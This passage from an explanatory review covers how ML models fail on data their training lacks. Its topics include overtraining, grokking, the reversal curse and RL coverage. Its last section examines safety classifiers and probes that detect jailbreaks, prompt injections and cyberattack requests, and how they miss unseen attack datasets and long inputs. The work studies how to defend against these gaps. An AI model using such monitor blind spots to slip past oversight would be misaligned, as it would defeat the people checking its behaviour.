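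"OOD" means something different here because the benchmarks test general abilities that the model had before fine-tuning. A lower score therefore means the model has forgotten something, not that it never had relevant data. As Springer and colleagues note, Kumar and colleagues had already argued in 2022 that fine-tuning can distort pretrained knowledge and so lower accuracy on unrelated or OOD tasks.

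Springer and colleagues add that longer pretraining makes a model easier to damage. They added random noise of a fixed size to the parameters of small models, and the resulting loss of accuracy grew with the amount of pretraining. Their theory explains this with a two-layer linear network that learns one feature at a time, from strongest to weakest. For a feature of strength s, learning it changes the error after noise by at least this amount:

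change in error ≥ c × s − s²

Here c depends on the amount of noise and the network's size. With c = 1, learning a feature of strength 3 can lower the error by up to 6, while learning one of strength 0.5 raises it by at least 0.25. The network learns weak features last, so longer pretraining eventually raises the error when noise is added to the parameters. Without noise, every feature improves the model.

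They did not find the decline in models with 7 billion parameters trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. In smaller models, the decline may not depend on token count alone. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, link it to lowering the learning rate towards the end of pretraining. In a model with 3 billion parameters, forgetting rose sharply when the developers began to lower the rate. The evidence is correlational, and Rofin and colleagues do not claim to have proved causation. Token count probably matters too, because the small models in the noise experiment all finished with a learning rate of zero and still became more sensitive with more tokens.

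Rofin and colleagues also compared fine-tuning runs that had reached the same training loss. Runs with a lower learning rate had forgotten less. A developer who must fine-tune for longer can therefore lower the learning rate to preserve more of the model's old abilities, but this doesn't add missing ones.

### More data of the same kind

The fivefold rise in error for hydrogen is an extreme case. In *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML*, Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko (2026) studied eight real prediction tasks, including flight delays, delivery times and bank fraud, with 10,000 to about ten million training examples. In seven of the tasks, the test data came from a later period than the training data. More data reduced error on the shifted test data for most models and tasks, and on many tasks error kept falling up to the largest training sets.

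These results are compatible with the materials study. Next year's flights leave from mostly the same airports and run late for mostly the same reasons, so much of what a model learns from past flights should still apply. In hydrogen compounds, however, energy depends on composition differently than it does in the compounds in the training data.

Image experiments that vary the size of the shift show both outcomes. In *Mixture Data for Training Cannot Ensure Out-of-distribution Generalization*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2023) trained networks to tell birds from cats using upright images and images rotated by 60 degrees. Adding training images steadily reduced error at other angles when the new rotation was small, but at large rotations the error stayed high and did not fall steadily. Mild and extreme blurring differed in the same way. The researchers suggest reserving the term "out-of-distribution"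 for data outside the convex hull of the training sources, which no weighted mixture of those sources could represent. Their theory guarantees good performance only inside the hull.

Extra data can also do harm when some of its labels are wrong. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, studied models that fit all their training examples, including mislabelled ones. To fit a wrong label, such a model has to use nuisance features, which are unrelated to the task. If the share of wrong labels stays constant, a larger dataset contains more of them, so the model relies on more nuisance features. In simulations with label noise, increasing the dataset raised accuracy on familiar data and lowered it on shifted data. Without label noise, accuracy on shifted data did not fall this way.

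In an invented example, a linear model gives a benign message a score of 1, and any positive score means benign. The model also gives a weight of 0.1 to each of k nuisance features, and in use each of these features is lower by 0.5 on average. The average score is then 1 − 0.05k. With 10 nuisance features it is 0.5 and the model is usually still right, but with 50 it is −1.5 and the model is usually wrong. If the shifts are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1, the chance of an error with 50 features is at least 89%, by Sanyal and colleagues' theorem.

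They also trained more than 400 networks to recognise objects in satellite images with heavy label noise. Among networks that fitted all the noisy labels, those with higher accuracy on familiar data had lower accuracy on shifted data. Where early stopping, a stronger regularisation penalty or a smaller size kept networks from fitting every label, higher accuracy on familiar data went with higher accuracy on shifted data. When labels are this noisy, stopping early improves accuracy on inputs outside the data because it keeps the model from memorising wrong labels.

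Language models can also get worse with more fine-tuning data. In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025), accuracy on factual questions rose as the number of fine-tuning examples grew from 60 to 240, peaked there, and often fell significantly with more. With 1,920 examples, accuracy depended heavily on how well the model knew the facts in them before fine-tuning.

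It's a different question whether developers should add data of a different kind from the inputs they care about. De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues (2023), in *The Value of Out-of-Distribution Data*, analyse a classifier that places a cut-off halfway between the averages of two classes. It has n examples from the distribution in use and m from a distribution shifted by an amount Δ. If σ is the standard deviation within each class, then:

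expected squared error of the cut-off = (m × Δ / (n + m))² + σ² / (n + m)

The first term is the bias from the shifted examples, and the second is random variation, which shrinks as the total number of examples grows. With n = 100, σ = 10 and Δ = 1.6, the two terms add up to 1.00 without shifted examples, 0.90 with 25 and 1.14 with 100. A few shifted examples help because they reduce the random variation more than they increase the bias. If the developer knows which examples are shifted, suitable weights for the two sets can prevent the later increase. Reweighting works here because the training set already contains examples from the distribution in use.

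### Larger models

A larger model can fit weaker patterns in its training data, and these may not hold elsewhere. Rubachev and colleagues trained 95,700 neural networks with about 10,000 to 10 million parameters. On test data from the training period, larger networks did better on almost every dataset, and their advantage grew with the amount of data. On shifted data, networks with around 100,000 parameters were large enough for the best results on most datasets, and increasing the size beyond a moderate level brought little or no consistent benefit.

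In the materials experiments, models with lower error on ordinary test data generally did better across the missing-element tasks. But when the missing element was hydrogen, fluorine or oxygen, the random forest, a simple model with relatively high error on ordinary data, came first or second. In the image experiments of Zhang and colleagues, a larger network initially beat a smaller one on an unfamiliar task but fell behind as the training set grew. A larger model may therefore do better or worse outside its training data, and its advantage on familiar data doesn't reliably predict which.

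### Who chooses the stopping point?

The effect of longer training also depends on which validation data the developer uses to choose a checkpoint. Rubachev and colleagues tested this by comparing settings and stopping points chosen on validation data from the training period with those chosen on validation data from the shifted conditions.

The choice of validation data made little difference with small training sets, but began to matter at around one million examples. When the validation data came from the training period, more training data could improve accuracy on that period while reducing it on the later one. This effect was strongest for neural networks on the weather, flight-delay and cooking-time tasks, and milder for boosted trees. When the validation data came from the shifted conditions, accuracy on the later period generally improved or held steady as training data increased.

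Later experiments used deliberately larger gaps. In one, all the training data for a weather model came from late spring, the validation data from June and the test data from July. Adding rows from late spring enlarged the training set without covering more of the year. An ordinary neural network, with its settings and stopping point chosen using the June data, generally held steady or improved as the spring data grew.

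TabPFN, a pretrained model that takes its training examples as part of its input, gave a different result. Adding June examples to the spring ones improved its July predictions considerably, and more June examples helped further. But as the number of spring examples grew, its July predictions eventually got worse anyway. The flight-delay and cooking-time tasks showed the same contrast. A few labelled examples from the new conditions helped in both uses, but adding them to a growing set of old data didn't stop the decline.

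## Can training ever reach cases the data lack?

In some experiments, models have learned to handle cases missing from their training data, sometimes just by training longer, so it is too strong to say that extra epochs can never help with an empty cell. But in these experiments something else favoured the right answers, such as the network's design or related examples in the data. Without anything like that, even 2 million training steps made no difference.

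### Training far past a perfect fit

Sometimes a network fits its training data perfectly, keeps getting new examples wrong for a long time, and then starts getting them right. Power and colleagues first reported this effect, called grokking, in 2022 on small algorithmic tasks. A developer who stopped training once the network had fitted its data would miss the later improvement.

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) studied grokking with two kinds of facts. An atomic fact is a single statement, such as "Michelle was born in 1964". An inferred fact combines two atomic ones. For example, "Barack's wife was born in 1964" follows from that statement and "Barack's wife is Michelle". They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to complete both kinds of fact without writing out intermediate steps.

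Wang and colleagues built an artificial world of 2,000 entities with 20 atomic facts each, or 40,000 in all. They trained the network on all of these and on about seven times as many inferred facts, but left 5% of the atomic facts out of every inferred fact used in training. Their first test used new combinations of atomic facts that had appeared in other combinations during training. Their second test used combinations of facts from the 5%, which the network had been trained on only individually.

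Training accuracy passed 99% after about 14,000 steps, but by then accuracy on the first test had not risen above 9.2%. Accuracy on that test became almost perfect after around 50 times as many steps. On the second test, accuracy was still zero after 2 million steps.

Extra training did fill empty cells in the first test, since none of those inferred facts occurred in the training data. Wang and colleagues explain this by how much the network has to store. It can memorise all of the facts separately, about 314,000, or it can store at most two copies of each atomic fact, at most 80,000 in total, and chain them together. Both solutions fit the training data, but training included weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, which favours the solution that stores less. Stronger weight decay made grokking happen sooner.

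The argument about the two moderation rules doesn't apply here, because the penalty favours one solution over the other and the extra steps give the penalty time to take effect.

The ratio of inferred to atomic facts mattered more than the number of facts. Adding entities at the same ratio changed neither result. But with 18 inferred facts per atomic fact, the network reached 96.7% on the first test before it finished fitting its training data, so it hardly needed the extra training.

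A late jump in accuracy, known as grokking, also does not prove that a network has learned a general rule. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) examined transformers that reuse the same parameters in several layers and found that they can grok without acquiring the mechanism that chains facts together, or acquire it without grokking.

### Why comparison worked and composition did not

Wang and colleagues also trained transformers on a comparison task, such as saying which of two people is older. They again left some atomic facts, here 10%, out of every training comparison. This time the transformers did generalise to those facts, again long after they had fitted their training data.

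To find out why, they traced which internal states affected the answer. They took a state from a run on a different input, inserted it into the original run and checked whether the answer changed. For two-step composition, the lower layers of the eight-layer network find the first fact (Barack's wife is Michelle), and the upper layers use the result to look up the second (Michelle was born in 1964).

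The upper layers therefore need their own copy of any fact used as a second step. The set-aside facts were never used that way in training, so no training example taught the upper layers to store them, and another million steps on the same examples wouldn't either. In the comparison task, the network looks up both ages at the same time in the lower layers, where it stores the set-aside facts along with all the others.

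If this explanation is right, a network whose upper and lower layers share their facts should succeed at composition too. Wang and colleagues made the last four layers use the same parameters as the first four. The network then began to generalise to the set-aside facts, though much more slowly than to ordinary new combinations. The training data had not changed, so the improvement came from the network's design.

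A harder version of the comparison task removed some people's ages from the training data and kept only some of their comparisons with other people. The network was 99.3% accurate when comparing two people whose ages were both missing, and it could work out most of the missing ages. The remaining comparisons largely determined these ages. For example, someone older than a 30-year-old and younger than a 32-year-old must be 31.

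### Unseen combinations in images

Vision researchers have found similar gains from longer training. In *Three approaches to facilitate DNN generalization to objects in out-of-distribution orientations*, Sakai, Sunagawa and colleagues (2021) trained networks to recognise digits, toy vehicles, cars and household objects. The training data included every object and every viewing condition, but not every combination of the two.

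Sakai and colleagues continued training to 1,000 epochs, even though accuracy on familiar combinations levelled off within 100. This "late-stopping" raised average accuracy on unseen combinations in 9 of 12 experiments, by up to 22.2 percentage points. The largest gain came when the training data already contained most of the combinations.

The researchers chose the learning rate by measuring accuracy on unseen combinations in a trial run. A developer with a true coverage gap couldn't do that without collecting some of the missing examples. The extra epochs were also not a safe default. When the researchers combined late-stopping with two other methods that usually helped on their own, the networks did worse than ordinary training in 7 of the 12 experiments.

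The number of combinations in the data has a more consistent effect. In *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020) asked whether a network trained on one car model only from the front and another only from the side could recognise the first from the side. When they spread a fixed number of training images over more combinations, accuracy on unseen combinations rose substantially, although accuracy on familiar combinations, which now had fewer images each, fell somewhat.

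Network design also mattered. Madan and colleagues compared a single network that predicted both the object and the viewpoint with two separate networks, one for each. The single network did as well or slightly better on familiar combinations, but the separate networks did much better on unseen ones. The single network still did worse on those when its width was doubled. A developer who chose between these designs using ordinary validation data would probably have picked the wrong one.

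In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) added training images without adding new combinations of properties. In one setting, images varied in two properties, such as shape and colour, with three values each. The training data contained only three of the nine combinations, with each value appearing in just one of them. With four times as many images, accuracy still dropped by 60–80% on unseen combinations.

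As the two-rules argument predicts, more of the same images can't separate shape from colour if every square is red and every circle is blue.

Training on more combinations improved accuracy on the unseen ones. Networks trained on fewer than about 10% of the combinations did no better than chance on the rest. With 25–75% of them, accuracy on unseen combinations reached 60–80%, and with more than 75% it exceeded 90% on most datasets. These figures are optimistic because Uselis and colleagues used the test combinations to pick each network's best checkpoint.

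They also proved that far fewer combinations can be enough in an ideal case. Suppose a network represents each image as the sum of one vector for its shape and another for its colour:

representation of a red square = vector for "red" + vector for "square"

If these vectors are sufficiently independent, two training combinations per value are enough to classify all the others. With ten shapes and ten colours, that is 20 of the 100 cells. The additive moderation model filled its empty cell for the same reason. But the networks in the experiments developed a strongly additive representation only after training on most of the combinations, so a developer can't rely on having one when the data are sparse.

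Pretraining provides some of this structure. CLIP and DINO, two families of vision models trained on large image collections, did better on unseen combinations than networks trained from scratch. They were still far from perfect, and they also improved when their final classifiers were trained on more combinations. Even very large collections have gaps. LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million captioned web images, has few or no examples of many plausible pairings, such as "melted apple".

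### A weather model without strong cyclones

Researchers can also test generalisation by removing cases from real data. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) does this with FourCastNet, an AI model that predicts the weather six hours ahead and uses each prediction as the next input. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but too rare to appear in the historical record.

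They removed every training sample in which air pressure at sea level fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere in the tropics. Lower pressure means a stronger storm, so this removed nearly all cyclones of Category 3 and above and shrank the dataset by a quarter. As a control, they trained another version on an equally small dataset that kept the strong cyclones. They trained each version five times from different random starting points and tested it on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, whose pressure fell below 970 hPa.

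The control did about as well as a model trained on all the data. The model without strong cyclones did much worse. Its forecasts barely went below 980 hPa, and when it started from a storm that was already stronger than any tropical cyclone in its training data, it predicted that the storm would weaken. For example, all its forecasts for Hurricane Lee, whose winds increased by 85 miles per hour in 24 hours in 2023, showed Lee weakening at first and never becoming more than a moderate storm.

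All the versions had similar accuracy on global weather, weaker cyclones and storm paths, so those measures would have given a forecaster no warning.

The model's training data included many storms outside the tropics with pressure below 988 hPa. These storms did not help because they get their energy from a different process and their winds are less closely tied to their pressure.

Training on strong cyclones from another ocean did help the model forecast them where it had seen none. Sun and colleagues trained one version without strong cyclones in the Western Pacific and another without those in the North Atlantic. Both correctly predicted that storms in the missing region would intensify, and many of their forecasts went well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 Western Pacific storms, the version trained without strong cyclones from that region did about as well as the full model. It otherwise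 did worse, perhaps because it had fewer strong cyclones to learn from overall. About half of the cyclones removed in the first experiment were in the Western Pacific.

Sun and colleagues checked whether their models respected a basic physical relationship between wind and pressure inside cyclones. The full model violated it about as badly as the model trained without strong cyclones, yet forecast Category 5 storms much better, so adherence to physics does not seem to explain the difference. They conclude that the missing training samples were the main cause of the second model's failure. They add that a weighted loss can improve forecasts of rare events in the training set but won't help with events that are absent from it.

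This experiment covers one model and one type of extreme weather. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) evaluated three newer models on 178 cyclones and found improvements in several respects. The two in operational use outperformed a leading physics-based forecast by more near cyclones than across the globe. But the evaluation did not retrain the models without strong storms, so it doesn't show whether they can extrapolate to intensities missing from their training data.

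### Facts learned in one direction

Training a language model on facts stated in only one order easily creates a coverage gap that is hard to notice. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3, an early large language model, on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The model was right 96.7% of the time when questions gave the description and asked for the name, as in "Who composed *Abyssal Melodies*?", but only 0.1% of the time when they gave the name and asked for the description. When it had learned facts with the name first and was then given the description, it assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random name.

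The cause is probably the training objective. These models predict text from left to right, so a sentence like "A is B" trains the model to predict B after A. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that the reverse question requires predicting A from B, which the sentence does not directly train. Giving the sentence a hundred times the weight reinforces the forward prediction but still does not directly train the reverse one.

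Berglund and colleagues tried several changes to the data, but none helped. They included 30 paraphrases of each fact, all in the original order. They added other facts in both orders, so that the model could learn that facts are reversible. They also enlarged the dataset from 3,000 examples to 40,000. The models could reverse a fact that appeared in the prompt, so they had the general rule but couldn't apply it to facts they had stored.

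The same asymmetry appeared with real people. GPT-4, a later model, correctly named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time but named the celebrity only 33% of the time when given the parent. Berglund and colleagues suspect that the pretraining data contain fewer sentences that put the parent first, though they could not check this.

Training on text in both directions fixes much of the reversal curse. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text twice, once normally and once with the word order reversed but names kept intact. These models did far better on reversal tasks than standard models trained with the same amount of computation.

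Another approach hides some words in a sentence and trains the model to fill them in. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested two versions. The first uses a model that reads the whole sentence at once. The second shows a left-to-right model a copy of the sentence with words hidden, followed by the full sentence. The table shows accuracy on facts the models learned in only one direction.

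| Dataset | Whole-sentence model | Left-to-right model with hidden words | Either model, if training never hides the first name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial facts | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The last column shows why the method works. Hiding A in "A is B" makes the model predict A from B, which ordinary training leaves out. Without that prediction, accuracy fell to zero. Coda-Forno and colleagues also found that the networks seem to store the two directions as separate entries instead of one fact, although their tests could only detect simple, linear links between the two.

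In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) added statements such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training data, but no reversed facts. A model with 1 billion parameters then answered 50% of reversed questions correctly, up from almost none.

This is the best counterexample in this group, because the added sentences contain no information about who is related to whom. Ma and colleagues explain it with a proof for a one-layer transformer. The identity statements change which solution gradient descent reaches, and the new solution also answers reversed questions. But the proof assumes that the network already represents "husband" and "wife" as opposite directions. Ma and colleagues treat this as an idealised version of something that models learn in pretraining. If so, the model combines the new facts with what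 it already learned about how the two relations correspond. Half of the answers were still wrong, so the method is not a full substitute for reversed examples.

### Learning from answers the model already gives

Reinforcement learning seems to avoid the coverage problem because the model produces its own training data. It writes several answers to a question, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. One common method, GRPO, compares each answer with the others in its group:

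update from one question = average over sampled answers of (score − group's average score) × (gradient that makes the answer more likely)

If all the answers in a group are wrong, they all have the same score, so every difference is zero and the question contributes nothing to the update.

How often this happens depends on the chance p that a single answer is correct:

chance of at least one correct answer in N samples = 1 − (1 − p)^N

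If the probability p of a correct answer is 1 in 1,000, a group of 16 samples contains a correct answer about 1.6% of the time. A long training run will produce some of these, and each one makes the next more likely. If p is zero, the model will never produce a correct answer, however many samples it draws.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Coverage Principle*, define a measure of this for whole sets of questions, which they call the coverage profile. It compares the model with a reference source of good answers:

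coverage profile at N = share of the reference's answers for which (probability under the reference) / (probability under the model) is at least N

Chen and colleagues prove that a good coverage profile, meaning a low one, is necessary and sufficient for Best-of-N to succeed. Best-of-N samples N answers and keeps the best one. The ratio in the coverage profile is the same kind of quantity as an importance weight.

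Suppose the reference always gives the one correct answer to each of 100 questions, and the model's chances of giving it are as follows.

| Model's chance of a correct answer | Questions | Expected solved, 16 samples each | Expected solved, 1,000 samples | Expected solved, 5,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 90 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 | 0.1 | 5.1 | 7.9 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

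The coverage profile is 10% at N = 16 and 2% at N = 2,000. More sampling recovers the eight rare cases but not the two absent ones. In practice, a language model rarely assigns an answer a probability of exactly zero, unless the sampling program discards unlikely words. But an answer with a probability of one in a trillion trillion is too unlikely to appear in any practical number of samples.

Chen and colleagues show that ordinary pretraining tends to produce good coverage, but only of what the pretraining data contain. They assume that those data include good answers to the task, and say there is little hope otherwise. The coverage profile also depends on the distribution it is measured against. Suppose a model learns to generate messages from the moderation data, where harmless role-play had a probability of 1 in 5,000 and did not appear in the sample. If the model never generates such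 a message, its coverage profile is only 0.02% relative to the training distribution, but 25% relative to the messages in use, a quarter of which are harmless role-play.

Longer pretraining doesn't always improve coverage. In an experiment on a graph-reasoning task, Chen and colleagues found that coverage could get worse during training while the model's overall fit to the data distribution kept improving.

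### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives language models new abilities or makes them more reliable at using old ones. Yue and colleagues (2025) argue for the second view. They tested models on problems with checkable answers before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the original models caught up and often solved more when given hundreds. This suggests that training had made the models more likely to give answers they could already produce.

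The card-game study's results on broader benchmarks fit this view. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the performance that fine-tuning had lost but did not exceed the earlier peak.

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), however, argue in *ProRL* that the earlier training runs were too short and too narrow. They trained a small model for longer on a wider range of tasks. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the original had failed on every attempt.

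A model that gets 256 samples wrong in a row could still have a true success rate as high as about 1.2%, with 95% confidence. Reinforcement learning can greatly increase success rates that start far lower than that. So this result is evidence against the idea that training only reinforces answers that a few hundred samples would have found, but it doesn't show that training reached an answer the original model could never produce.

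Training in stages can also teach a model to solve problems that it almost never solves at first. Suppose a problem needs two independent skills, and the model applies each correctly once in 1,000 attempts. It will solve the problem once in a million attempts, too rarely for direct training to be practical. But if the developer first trains the model on easier problems that need only one of the skills, and raises its success rate on each skill to one half, it will solve the full problem a quarter of the time. A group of 16 answers will then almost always contain a correct one.

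Whether this counts as a new ability depends partly on the definition. For a developer, it means the original model's success rate on a hard problem doesn't set a fixed limit on what reinforcement learning can achieve. The staged approach depends on suitable easier problems and a scoring program that recognises the right answers. If the model never shows one of the two skills, the product of the chances stays at zero.

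Training a moderation classifier this way would also require a scoring program that can check whether harmless role-play should pass. If the program relies on the labels from the original 1,000 messages, it cannot score answers about harmless role-play, because those messages include no examples of it.

### What can fill an empty cell?

When a model handles a missing case correctly, the information has to come from somewhere. It may come from the model's design, as when Wang and colleagues made the upper and lower layers share parameters. Some probes, which are small classifiers trained on a larger model's activations, can handle inputs longer than any in their training data for a similar reason. The information may also come from other cases in the data that share structure with the missing one, such as cyclones in another ocean or the chemical neighbours of a missing element. Or it may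 come from the pretraining data, which can contain many examples of a case that is missing only from the fine-tuning data.

The last possibility is probably the most important for a moderation classifier built on a language model. Web text is full of stories, plays and games, so the model may already distinguish a villain's speech in a story from a real threat. The classifier might then allow harmless role-play even if it was trained on no labelled examples of it.

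Fine-tuning may instead teach the classifier to rely on the disguise even if it could have used the content, as with the Waterbirds network trained without exceptions. More epochs or heavier weights on the same messages could strengthen its reliance on either one. Testing the classifier on a few dozen labelled examples of harmless role-play would show which it has learned to use. If it already has the useful features, training on a small number of these examples may also be enough to correct it.

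## Do safety classifiers fail on inputs their training data miss?

A safety classifier, also called a guardrail, labels the inputs or outputs of an AI system as harmful or benign. Developers build many of these classifiers on language models. In tests, such classifiers often fail on kinds of input that their labelled examples lack, even though the language models have learned from far more text than any collection of labelled attacks contains. The size of the failure varies widely. Reweighting the labelled examples did not help in the most direct test so far, but a new classifier design closed one large gap without new training data.

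### Leaving out a whole dataset

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes to tell malicious inputs from benign ones. The data came from 18 public datasets with about 105,000 examples, 47% of them malicious. The malicious examples included direct requests for harmful content, jailbreaks (attempts to make a model ignore its safety training) and prompt injections (instructions planted in material the model is processing, such as an email). The benign examples included everyday questions and business emails. The main probe was a linear classifier that reads 4,096 numbers from the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta.

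Fomin tested the probes in two ways. Ordinary cross-validation shuffles all the data together, splits it into five parts, and tests on each part after training on the other four, so every dataset contributes to both training and testing. Leave-one-dataset-out testing tests on each dataset after training on all the others. For these tests, Fomin merged two similar datasets, leaving 17.

The main measure was AUC, the share of malicious–benign pairs in which the malicious input gets the higher score. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. With cross-validation, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.996, misranking about 4 pairs in 1,000. When whole datasets were left out of training, it scored 0.912, misranking about 88 in 1,000. The gap was at least as large in two of the three other models.

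| Language model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, dataset left out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

A 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.910 with datasets left out, no better than the version with 8 billion.

These averages combine successes and failures. The probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of the attacks in one left-out dataset, InjecAgent, but only 42.8% of the harmful requests in another, HarmBench. On the smallest Qwen model, the probe caught none of the InjecAgent attacks. A gap that is harmless with one language model therefore may not be harmless with another.

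Missing data also caused false alarms. One dataset consists of ordinary business emails from the energy company Enron. The probe wrongly flagged 0.8% of the Enron emails in the test set when its training data included other Enron emails, and 17.4% when Fomin left Enron out, although the two figures come from different samples. The other email datasets contain mostly or only attacks, so leaving out Enron leaves many harmful emails and few harmless ones, which is close to the empty cell in the moderation example. This imbalance may explain the false alarms, but Fomin did not test that explanation.

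Similar examples from other datasets can partly fill a gap. Fomin also tested leaving out whole categories of attack. Accuracy on direct harmful requests fell from 71.1% with one dataset missing to 44.6% with the whole category missing, probably because the two datasets in that category closely resemble each other. Accuracy on jailbreaks and prompt injections fell by only about one point. It rose by 9.9 points on one prompt-injection dataset, so related data can also make a probe less accurate.

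Some drops are smaller. In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026), a classifier trained on HarmBench lost about 5 points of F1 when tested on another safety dataset, and a baseline method lost about 7. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct.

### Recognising the dataset instead of the attack

Six of Fomin's datasets contain only malicious examples and five contain only benign ones. A probe that recognises one of these datasets, perhaps by its formatting, can therefore label its examples correctly without using their content. Fomin calls features that work this way dataset shortcuts. They resemble the backgrounds in Waterbirds, except that a new dataset may have a "background" that never occurs in training.

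The information needed for such shortcuts is easy to extract from the activations. Using the same activations as the main probe, a linear classifier identified the source dataset 89.1% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing. Its accuracy was 96.6% with features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once.

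To find out which features the malicious-input probe relied on, Fomin measured how much of each feature's coefficient remained after removing a dataset:

retention = lowest value, over all left-out datasets, of (coefficient without that dataset) / (coefficient with all the data)

Fomin describes a feature whose coefficient falls from 2.0 with all the data to 0.06 without one of the datasets, so its retention is at most 3%. Of the 50 features with the largest coefficients in the Llama probe, 14 had a retention below 50% and so counted as shortcuts. That cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. Moving it to 30% would halve the number of shortcuts, and 70% would double it.

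Fomin doesn't claim that these shortcuts cause the gap, and the evidence for that is weaker than the evidence that they exist. Deleting all 14 features changed AUC by only 0.1 points, probably because other features carry much of the same information. When Fomin removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset, average accuracy on left-out datasets fell by 1.75 points, with a gain of 21.4 points on one dataset and a loss of 34.4 on another. Some of the information that identifies a dataset therefore seems to help identify attacks too. The gap also averaged 12.5 points of accuracy across five datasets with substantial numbers of both labels, so it isn't confined to datasets with a single label.

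### Reweighting the safety data

Fomin then tried several weightings on the Llama-3.1-8B probe. The first weights each example by one divided by the size of its dataset, so an example from HarmBench (400 examples) counts 37.5 times as much as one from the largest dataset (15,000). The second uses the square root of the dataset's size, which reduces that ratio to about 6. A third balances the categories of attack, and two more balance malicious and benign examples.

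| Weighting | Change on left-out datasets, in points |
|---|---|
| One over dataset size | −1.0 |
| One over square root of dataset size | −0.5 |
| Attack categories balanced | −0.8 |
| Labels balanced by dataset | 0.0 |
| Labels balanced over all data | −0.1 |

None of these weightings improved the result. The changes appear to be in accuracy, which was 81.8% without weighting, while the 8.4-point gap is in AUC, so one can't be subtracted from the other. But a method that closed much of the gap should at least have raised accuracy. The first three rows are more informative than the last two, which add little evidence because the ordinary probe already balanced the labels.

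When HarmBench is left out, its 400 examples contribute no loss to reweight, so the loss weights can only change how much the other 16 datasets count. The fading of loss weights' effect in networks with more parameters than examples is probably not the cause here. This probe had about 25 training examples per parameter and a penalty on large parameters, so the weights could have a lasting effect on the solution. They did move the average slightly, in the wrong direction.

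This is one experiment with a simple probe on one language model. Fomin did not tune the methods exhaustively, reported only average changes for the weightings, and did not test GroupDRO. Two other methods did slightly better. Training the probe's features to make datasets hard to identify added 0.4 points, though the results were unstable, and deleting shortcut features from a Gemma probe added 0.7 points.

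### The Gemini probes and long inputs

Google DeepMind's probes for its Gemini models are the clearest counterexample. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their standard training set had 3,175 examples: 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 short benign inputs and 41 attacks spread over several turns of a conversation. The test data also included inputs of up to about a million tokens, which contained whole code repositories.

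They trained each probe for 1,000 epochs and found little or no overfitting on their validation data. But the validation data they used to set the probes' thresholds, like the training data, had no long inputs, so it couldn't be used to measure how well the probes handled them.

One of the standard designs was an attention probe. It computes a value v and a positive weight a for each token, then averages over the entire input:

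score = (a₁ × v₁ + … + aₙ × vₙ) / (a₁ + … + aₙ)

The researchers selected a new design, the Max of Rolling Means Attention Probe, which computes the same kind of average within every ten-token window and uses the highest average as its score.

| Probe | Long inputs in training? | Harmful long inputs missed | Benign long inputs flagged | Harmful short inputs missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | No | 87.88% | 0.0% | 9.98% |
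| Attention | Yes | 1.34% | 1.17% | 9.40% |
| Rolling means | No | 3.03% | 1.23% | 8.58% |

The attention probe trained on short inputs did about as well as the others on short attacks, so a test on short inputs would not have revealed that it missed long ones. Adding long inputs to its training data almost eliminated these misses but made training 22 times as expensive, because the activations for such long inputs don't fit in the training chips' memory. The new design achieved nearly the same result when trained only on short inputs.

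The new probe had the same kind of training data and the same number of epochs as the one that failed. Its design supplied the information missing from the data, so new examples are not the only way to fill a coverage gap. A probe that scores ten tokens at a time can treat a long input as many short passages, each similar in length to passages it has trained on. This builds in the assumption that a harmful passage is still harmful when the surrounding input is longer. The assumption suits this task, just as sharing parameters between layers suited the two-step facts in the grokking experiments.

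Other designs relied on less suitable assumptions. One took each of its 20 internal scores at the highest-scoring token and added them up. It caught every harmful long input but also flagged 82.14% of the benign ones. Without labelled long inputs, a developer could not have told this design from the successful one.

Kramár and colleagues had long inputs for testing. They also searched for new probe designs with AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses a language model to write and improve programs, and the feedback that guided the search included errors on long inputs. Long inputs therefore influenced how the successful probes were developed and chosen, even though the probes were not trained on them.

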